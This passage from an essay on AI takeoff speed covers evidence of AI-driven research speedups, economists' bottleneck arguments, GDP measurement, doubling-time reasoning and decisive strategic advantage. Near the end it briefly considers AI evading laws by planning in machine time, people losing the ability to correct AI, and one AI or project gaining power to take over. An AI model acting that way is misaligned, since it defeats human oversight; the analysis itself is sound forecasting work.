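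Training models to reason step by step is another plausible explanation for the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 change.

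Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that either explanation should make an intelligence explosion seem more likely. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI caused the speedup, the first link is stronger than he had thought. If reasoning training caused it, the third link is stronger, because research effort yields more progress.

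The second half of that argument is less convincing, since reasoning training may have been a lucky one-off discovery. Davidson raises his estimate only moderately. He thinks a twofold speedup from extra labour shows that a shortage of chips isn't already blocking most progress, but chips could still become the bottleneck later.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's other new evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. In November OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

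*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use much more computing power within a few months. The timing fits well, though gw doesn't claim to have shown that this happened.

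If AI's abilities had begun improving seven times as fast, other measures should also show a break, but two broad capability indexes don't. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, a difference that capability tests reflect and pretraining loss doesn't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to test.

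Loss is an incomplete measure of self-improvement. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed the 2024 speedup at OpenAI, which came largely from that stage.

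Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. This supports the idea that software alone can improve AI a great deal. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing.

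## Whether bottlenecks would hold growth down

Many economists expect the economy to change slowly even if AI improves very fast, because doubling the efficiency of software doesn't double the number of houses, operations or restaurant meals. Moll and Imas (2026) make this case in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, though they think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They say the uncertainty is enormous and don't call this a forecast.

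They are responding to much higher estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of growth of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, perhaps more than once.

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before asking how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth also has to start from about 2 percent, and if it stayed there for five years, the economy would have to grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by the fifteenth year.

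Asking whether a growth forecast seems plausible is a useful check on careless numbers, but people's sense of what is plausible isn't evidence about AI. Few people in 1980 would have guessed that China's economy could grow about tenfold in 25 years.

Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. Once machines can replace workers, a textbook model produces an explosion. They argue that such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to hold:

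1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

This list can make the outcome look less likely than it is, because its five conditions are related. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. Fast growth may not need the fifth condition, since Binder's calculation of a yearly doubling assumes no new technology.

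### When only one of two tasks gets cheaper

The second condition matters most. Suppose, for example, that a firm needs one worker-day of design and one of installation for every kitchen, and no customer will buy one without the other. It has 100 workers on equal pay, so at first 50 design, 50 install, and they finish 50 kitchens a day. AI then doubles the designers' productivity every year, and designers move to installation as the firm needs fewer of them.

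| Year | Kitchens per day | Growth over the year | Design's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 50% |
| 1 | 67 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 89 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 94 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 97 | 3% | 3% |

Designers become 32 times as productive in five years, but output only nearly doubles. It can never more than double, because at that point all 100 workers would be installing. Growth falls every year even though AI keeps improving at the same pace.

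Economists call installation a "weak link" here, and they call the shift in spending "cost disease", a term associated with the economist William Baumol. Work that doesn't get more productive becomes relatively expensive, because employers have to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere. It takes up a growing share of spending, while the share that goes to fast-improving work shrinks to almost nothing.

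A task that gets cheaper doesn't always take a smaller share of spending. If AI cut the price of translation by 90% and people bought twenty times as much, they would spend twice as much on it. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if people are fairly unwilling to swap expensive things for cheap ones, as they are with kitchens.

Charles Jones, an economist whose equation for research appears in many models of AI progress, thinks bottlenecks limit most of the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's summary of his work, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that economic growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year even though computing power has risen about 100 million times.

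Jones and a fellow economist, Christopher Tonetti, estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people to faster-improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their work from Princeton (2026).

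*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a projection in which the takeoff is very soft. Output is 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder replies that workers can move to the tasks machines can't do. If people still have to handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can join those already doing it, and together they can do 20 times as much of it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that by then engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the last task too.

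The same arithmetic applied to the kitchen firm, where people kept one of two tasks and output could double. The table extends it to other shares and shows the average growth rate if the economy used all the available room for growth in 15 years. It excludes ordinary growth from other causes.

| Share of today's work that still needs people | Largest possible rise in output | Average growth over 15 years |
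|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1-fold | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4.7% |
| 25% | 4-fold | 9.7% |
| 5% | 20-fold | 22% |
| 1% | 100-fold | 36% |

By this estimate, Moll and Imas's baseline fits an economy in which about half of today's work still needs people in 2041. If human labour were the only bottleneck, people would have to keep about a quarter of the work, far more than one task in 20, to hold average growth below 10 percent until then.

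The real ceiling would be lower for some years, because former accountants can't immediately become surgeons and the economy needs enough machines to do the other 19 tasks. Binder's reply is still right about the case he describes. Jones doesn't really contradict it, since he writes that growth will accelerate once "the vast majority" of weak links are gone. Jones expects that to take a long time, while Binder's calculation starts after it has happened.

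Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on the pace of automation. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. This is consistent with the table because growth can be briefly high while automation is spreading. With tasks in fixed proportions, automating 30 percent of the work raises output by at most 43 percent, and two years of 20 percent growth would reach that limit. Growth would then fall back unless automation continued.

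Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it, however good the machines are. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" as something that might remain scarce. Binder accepts that people may want human babysitters and singers, and that their services will become expensive. But he considers these services irrelevant to how fast physical production can grow, because a machine economy doesn't need them to build more machines.

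Weak links also mean that a failure in a small part of the economy can greatly reduce output, which is why cyber incidents are on Moll and Imas's list. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, a tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that a tenfold loss on the same tasks cuts output by 68 percent at first. His real-world example is much milder. When Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November 2026, the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights, and crews used manual workarounds. People usually find a substitute for a broken step, so attacks seem more likely to interrupt fast growth than to prevent it.

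### Fast minds and slow institutions

The futurist Max More makes a related argument about time rather than money. However quickly an AI thinks, it still has to work through people and institutions that move at human speed. It has to wait for suppliers to deliver, customers to sign contracts, courts to rule and officials to issue permits.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, four for research and six for trials and approval. An AI that does the research a thousand times as fast gets the drug to patients in just over six years. That is a large benefit, but it makes the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

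If More is right, the takeoff would be soft almost by definition, because nothing important could happen much faster than people could act. But his argument weakens as the takeoff proceeds and AI stops needing those people, so it is weakest near the end, when speed would be most dangerous. For example, a company whose robots mine the ore, make the parts and assemble the next robots has far fewer outsiders to wait for than a drug company does.

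Companies are among the slow institutions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that American firms are adopting AI rapidly, but that most still use it lightly or not at all. Binder points out that generative AI has nevertheless spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He expects AGI to spread faster still, because hiring it would be like hiring a skilled worker. Moll and Imas disagree, arguing that AI is different from a million new workers joining the economy.

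They probably have different systems in mind. Companies need to reorganise work around today's AI, but they wouldn't need to for AGI as Binder imagines it. If such a system arrived, companies should adopt it faster than they adopted any past technology, though managers would still need some time to trust it.

Binder also argues that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for the date, but slow adoption can also lengthen the takeoff. If automation doubles output and every firm automates in the same year, the economy grows 100 percent that year, even if they had all waited five years first. If firms automate at different times over a decade, growth averages 7 percent a year, which makes the takeoff softer.

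He gives a similar answer on regulation. If one American state bans the robots, builders will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gives them up, China may not. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. He expects that some country would allow them because the profits would be enormous.

This makes a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast. A small permissive country would still need machine tools and chips from countries that might refuse to sell them. Even without a ban, licences, inspections and planning disputes could stretch the build-out over decades in the countries that now have most of the world's industry. Growth in the United States could stay in single digits for quite a while even during an automated boom abroad.

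### Who would buy it all

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that studies of AI and growth deal almost entirely with supply, and that few address what the extra productivity will be for. Growth reflects the satisfaction of people's needs and wants, so a technology has to solve problems people care about as well as make workers more productive.

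Binder doesn't expect demand to run out soon. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings.

But people who want a house may not be able to pay for it. Coyle describes a set of scenarios from Anthropic in which growth reaches 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year. In the fastest, unemployment reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among people who do cognitive work. If wages fell faster than governments redistributed the gains, companies could have too few customers for what their machines can produce.

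Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that very high reinvestment might weaken AI developers' incentive to keep innovating. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, leaving a smaller consumer market, which is where developers ultimately earn their returns.

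This objection applies most strongly to the fastest forecasts, which assume that people reinvest nearly everything. Those forecasts could still be right, because competition could keep reinvestment high. A government that wants more weapons than its rival can keep investing without consumer demand. Demand therefore looks more likely to limit a peaceful, commercial takeoff than one driven by military competition.

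### When factories double and GDP doesn't

Binder and his critics also measure different things. He forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because full automation would upset the prices that any conversion relies on. Moll and Imas forecast GDP, though they agree that it may miss some of AI's benefits.

A guest on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* explains that "Real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians can't add up cars and haircuts directly, so they weight the growth of each by how much people spend on it. When something becomes very cheap, its weight can shrink.

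Suppose people initially spend 10 percent of their money on manufactured goods and 90 percent on services. Each year, factories double their output, the price of goods falls by two-thirds, and services grow 2 percent with no change in price. With weights taken from the start of each year, GDP grows 11.8 percent in the first year but only 4 percent in the fifth, because goods have fallen to 2 percent of spending. Yet by the end of the fifth year, factories produce 32 times as much as they did at the start.

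In this example, Moll would win his bet even though an industrial explosion had happened. He and Andrew Ho have bet that American GDP per person won't grow 15 percent in any single year by the end of 2033. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they would pay $240,000 if they lose and receive $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen if they win. At those odds, MacAskill's side would expect to make money if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. The contract measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count.

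GDP would probably still show the start of an industrial explosion, because it counts new factories as investment and Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and other physical goods at first. It would diverge from industrial growth later, once goods became cheap and people spent most of their money on other things.

Binder argues that military power depends on how much a country can build, not on what its products sell for. A takeoff that gave a country 32 times as many factories would therefore make it far more dangerous to its neighbours than GDP growth of 4 percent suggests.

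### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Harford (2025) compares two of them in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain conditions, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points over the next few years.

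Different assumptions about AI explain much of this disagreement. Binder complains that Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's widely cited estimate, in which AI adds about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade, essentially assumes no progress beyond AI's 2023 abilities. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.

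More of the disagreement comes from the periods they consider. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Binder asks what happens after AGI arrives and doesn't say when that will be. Both sides would be right if, for example, AGI arrived in 2045, growth stayed below 5 percent until then, and physical output started doubling every year or two some time later.

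Moll and Imas disagree with Binder about some facts. They expect AI to leave many messy jobs to people for years, while Binder thinks a machine that can do all remote work can soon do physical work too. The two sides also disagree about how easily AI workers would fit into existing companies, and whether anyone would invest enough to build the automated factories. Good evidence on these questions would narrow their disagreement, but more evidence that AI is improving quickly wouldn't, since Moll and Imas already accept that.

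The dispute is partly about whether past automation is a good guide to AI's effects. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest form of an automation process that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. Someone who accepts that view will expect steady growth to continue. Binder replies that no earlier machine could replace nearly all the remaining workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. That conclusion is sensible, but it leaves open how likely explosive growth is.

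Moll and Imas suspect that technologists extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy. They are probably partly right, because AI has worked best in software so far. But economists also extrapolate from what they know, which is two centuries of data in which people always kept a large share of the work.

### AI in the 2026 growth figures

AI has had a small effect on American GDP so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the stock market boom that came with it. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which count towards the GDP of the countries that made them rather than American GDP,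 so the effect on world output was presumably larger.

These estimates cover the demand the boom created but not any gains in productivity. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect and attribute the recent improvement in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment straight away, but can understate the wider gains in productivity. Companies also often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense rather than an investment.

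Moll and Imas would expect small effects at this stage, but these aren't evidence against Binder, who writes that current systems are not close to AGI. Factory building would be a more direct sign of an industrial explosion than GDP, because the build-out Binder describes begins with machinery and construction. According to Furman's figures, American spending on new factories, adjusted for construction costs, fell 22 percent over the past year.

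## Inferring a soft or hard takeoff from a growth rate

If automated factories started to double every year, many people would conclude that the takeoff was soft, because a thousandfold rise would take a decade. People draw the opposite conclusion about AI software, which might double its efficiency every few months. Both conclusions rest on the same timescale argument:

1. Some process, such as the growth of automated industry, doubles in a time D.
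2. The takeoff needs N doublings.
3. The takeoff therefore lasts N × D.
4. That is longer (or shorter) than some limit.
5. The takeoff is therefore soft (or hard).

The multiplication is valid as long as D stays the same. The rest of the inference depends on choices that forecasters often leave unstated, and a different choice can change whether the takeoff is labeled soft or hard.

### Ten doublings of automated industry

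Suppose a takeoff consists of ten doublings of industry, starting on the day machines can do all the work. The table gives three paths it might follow.

| Path | Length of each doubling, in years | Size after five years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 32 times | 10 years |
| Accelerating | 1 for the first three, 1/2 for the next three, 1/4 for the next three, then 1/8 | 256 times | 5.4 years |
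| Slow start | 4, then 2, then 0.88 for the other eight | 2.8 times | 13 years |

If a soft takeoff lasts ten years or more and a semi-hard one lasts one to ten, the accelerating path is semi-hard, the slow-start path is soft, and the constant path falls exactly on the boundary. Under LessWrong's bands, all three would be soft, because each takes years.

On the accelerating path, the growth rate doubles after every third doubling of industry. If the rate rose smoothly at the same pace instead of in steps, the total time would fall to 3.9 years.

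The slow start combines figures from different versions of Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The four-year and two-year doublings include construction delays and some consumption, but the 0.88-year doubling includes neither. If every doubling included both, the later ones would take about 2.2 years each and the total would be about 24 years. If none did, the total would be about 11 years. The model's total therefore ranges from about 11 to 24 years depending on these assumptions, even with technology fixed.

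### Which quantity is doubling

Binder writes that there is no single "economy doubles" milestone, because industries grow at very different speeds. He measures the takeoff by electricity, but someone who counted machine tools would find a much faster takeoff in the same economy.

GDP might not double at all. According to Sanders, Sam Altman said in December 2026 that AI is "massively deflationary" and that GDP may fall while people's quality of life rises a lot. If he is right, a forecaster waiting for ten doublings of GDP might never see them, even after AI had transformed the world.

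On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests tracking physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the previous human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI automated all their scientists' intellectual work. The answer affects how dangerous a lead in AI would be, because even six months could decide a war if it gave one country weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's.

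The timescale argument is most useful when D describes whatever could do the harm. Often several things could, and a hard conclusion about any one of them rules out a soft conclusion overall. For example, slow growth in steel production doesn't justify a soft conclusion if AI's ability to break into computers doubles every month.

### How many doublings make a takeoff

Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, is an arbitrary endpoint, and industry on Earth may not reach it. By Binder's energy figures, covering all the land with solar panels would allow a little over eight doublings if energy use rose in proportion to output. Stopping at eight would shorten the constant-growth path to eight years and make it a semi-hard takeoff.

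For AI itself, people usually measure takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, and Cotra calls both terms "very slippery". She thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder kind of AI in mind. This makes their takeoffs look longer because they start counting earlier. Starting early matters most when the first doublings are the slowest. On the slow-start path, the first two doublings take six of the thirteen years, so a forecaster who started counting after them would get a takeoff of seven years.

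Forecasters would have less freedom to choose N if they named an event that ends the takeoff and worked out how much growth it requires. The table does this for three events, assuming that output or capital doubles every year while everyone else's stays constant.

| Event | Rise needed | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country produces four times as much as a rival that was its equal | 4-fold | 2 | 2 years |
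| Everyone can live like a wealthy American | 10-fold | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
| A company with $1 trillion of physical capital matches the rest of the world | 400-fold | 8.6 | 8.6 years |

The last row uses a figure of about $400 trillion for the world's productive capital, from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). All three events would come before the tenth doubling. The length of the takeoff on the constant path therefore depends on which event a person is worried about, and might be two years for war or a little over three for poverty.

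### Whether the doubling time stays the same

Philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this idea rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The same objection applies to a forecast of a soft takeoff that extends a one-year doubling time for a decade.

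In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects D to fall from a year to between four and eight months once production methods suit cheap robot labour. Using that range for the last eight doublings of the slow start gives a total of 8.7 to 11.3 years, which spans the ten-year line. Binder also expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to invent technology that changes production even more.

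A forecaster can drop the assumption that D is constant by estimating each doubling time separately and adding them up. This is better, but the first few doublings are a poor guide to the later ones. Suppose industry doubles in four years and then in two. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, the total converges on eight years and the curve heads for a singularity. On the slow-start path, though, the doubling time stops falling at 0.88 years, and by the eighth year industry is only about 19 times its original size.

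After six years, these two histories look identical. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know why the doubling time fell. If the economy was only shifting from shops and offices to machine-tool makers, the acceleration should end once the economy has the right mix of industries, but if the machines were getting better at building machines, the acceleration could continue.

### What a world average hides

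A soft takeoff for the world can include a much faster one in a single country. Suppose a country with 5 percent of world output automates and doubles its output every year, while output in the rest of the world grows 3 percent a year. World output grows about 8 percent in the first year and takes 4.2 years to double. By then, the country's output has doubled more than four times and makes up 46 percent of the world total, and it passes half about three months later.

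The gap between countries depends on saving as well as technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If this continued for ten years, the first would produce 55 times as much, even though their machines are equally good.

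Forethought examines what happens if growth accelerates. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, but under hyperbolic growth the larger one has the higher growth rate. Suppose two countries follow the same hyperbolic equation, and the larger starts at twice the size of the smaller and would become infinite after five years. It is three times as large after two and a half years, six times after four, and eleven times after four and a half.

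This calculation leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the countries in the rest of the world traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or group of allies would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

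Other countries could also copy the leader's technology, and Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most factories and factory workers are. If a German company learned to build better robots by using American AI, the robots and the factories that made them would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if its government worked hard to stop its technology from spreading.

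A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time. Forethought would bet against this happening straight after AGI, when it expects physical capital to double in about a year. In a later addition, Forethought says it is more plausible if AI has already been through a software intelligence explosion.

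A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that even a small nation could do so with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in the intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the secret research, no human employees are left to leak it. The commenter adds that other countries would have to refrain from attacking the nation or cutting off its trade, which seems unlikely when they can see what is happening.

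A forecaster can allow for all this by applying the timescale argument to the fastest-growing country or company that could act alone, as well as to the world. The forecaster must also estimate how quickly others catch up. RAND, an American research organisation, describes one view in which early leads in AGI erode and the main uncertainty is how fast, and another in which the leader secures a permanent advantage.

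### How a short lead could be decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one actor could gain overwhelming power even during a soft takeoff. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for the ability to take over the world, whether or not anyone uses it. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects, but still put at least a 30 percent chance on one project, or one AI, gaining that ability.

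He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He argues that if technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better, because it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and needs to keep them for only a few years. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up much, since they would still depend on humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still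 built its first bomb four years after the United States.

He imagined a leading project that starts a year ahead and whose lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of industrial-era progress, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

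Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, which puts them a year behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals discover the same 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

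He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most progress comes from public research, the gap in seconds shrinks, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He thought a corporation that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff might well keep such a lead. A company could also gain control of a government by lobbying, without having to defeat it in a war. After the correction, a decisive lead in a soft takeoff looks possible but less likely, and it depends mostly on how much of the progress the leader makes itself.

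Industrial output is a simpler example of the danger. Binder points out that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as the other. At today's doubling time of about 23 years, the same head start means producing 6 percent more, and if output doubled every six months, it would mean producing 16 times as much. The ratio stays the same as long as both countries grow at the same rate.

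A soft takeoff can therefore last ten years and still leave a country helpless against a rival that started two years earlier. But that advantage ends if both countries reach the same limit, such as a shortage of land for solar panels, because the one behind would reach it two years later. Forethought suggests that the leader could keep its advantage by taking most of the solar system's resources before the others caught up.

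### How much changes while people respond

The one-year and ten-year limits are conventions, and crossing them neither creates nor removes any danger. It is more informative to measure how much changes in the two years a legislature might need to pass a law. Industry grows fourfold in that time on the constant path, while on the slow-start path it grows 1.4-fold in the first two years and almost fivefold in the last two.

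Legislators would find it much harder to keep up near the end of the accelerating path. Two years before the tenth doubling is complete, industry is 13 times its original size, and it then grows another 76-fold. Legislators who started work on a law at that point would be regulating a very different economy by the time they passed it, even though the whole takeoff lasts more than five years.

The number of problems also matters, because governments might cope with any one of them in a few years but not with all of them together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, on problems such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space and the treatment of digital beings.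 If a century of progress took four years, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after half a century's worth of new technology.

In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel expects the change to come slowly enough for people "to watch and feel it happen". But they could watch it happen and still be unable to change the result in time.

AI might think much faster than people do. At 50 times human speed, a month would give it about four years of thinking, and the constant path would give it 500 years. Measured in machine time, even a takeoff of a few months would count as soft, which makes the label useless to the people living through it. But machine time still matters, because an AI that wanted to get around a new law would have a century to plan during the two years the legislature spent passing it.

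People could use equally fast AI themselves, but only for some steps. If a law takes six months of research and 18 months of negotiation and voting, AI could cut the research to less than four days, but the law would still take about 18 months. The best yardstick therefore uses machine time for the steps people are willing to hand over to AI and human time for the rest.

People could shorten the process further by letting AI negotiate and decide as well, but they would then be relying on the thing they were trying to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI, and suggest preparing for them now. According to Sanders, Altman wants limits on AI so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future". This reason also judges the pace of change by what people can follow.

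### When software moves first

Slow industrial growth doesn't make a takeoff soft if AI software has already improved enormously. Suppose software becomes a thousand times as capable in eight months, and industry then takes ten years to grow a thousandfold. The whole process takes ten years and eight months, which counts as soft under every band based on years. But people may have lost the ability to correct the AI by the end of the first eight months, when almost nothing outside the data centres had changed.

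Cotra describes a common "fast takeoff" view in which AI that fully automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. The AI would then need only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. The ten-year estimate for industry would no longer apply, because it is based on factories doubling at the rate today's technology allows.

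On the "slow" view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also automate the physical work behind it, including making chips. People would see factories and robots change before AI had fully automated science. Even in this kind of takeoff, Cotra expects the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

Slow industrial growth is therefore good evidence for a soft takeoff only if software can't advance much faster than industry grows. Whether it can depends on how much AI researchers can achieve with the chips they already have and on the generation time of new AI systems, and estimates of how fast industry could double don't measure either.

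A takeoff can also start soft and finish hard. Suppose AI capability doubles once a year for five years and then once a month for five months. It rises 32-fold in the first five years and another 32-fold in the last five months. The average doubling time over the whole takeoff is six and a half months, which is much shorter than the doubling time in the first phase and much longer than in the second.

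Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes how something like this could happen if AI improved gradually until it was slightly below human level and then crossed a threshold. It quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world already "far up the slope" of a slow one. He finds it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI without first having weaker AI that a capable group could use to decide a conflict.

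A soft start would help because everyone would know that AI was going to transform the world, and governments would have time to write laws. But safety methods that worked on the earlier systems might fail on the later ones, and the first project across the threshold could still gain a huge advantage. Issawiki suggests describing the period before the threshold separately from the speed after it. That seems right, since a single label would hide either the years available for preparation or the later months when change was too fast for people to react.

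### Company leaders who say the singularity has begun

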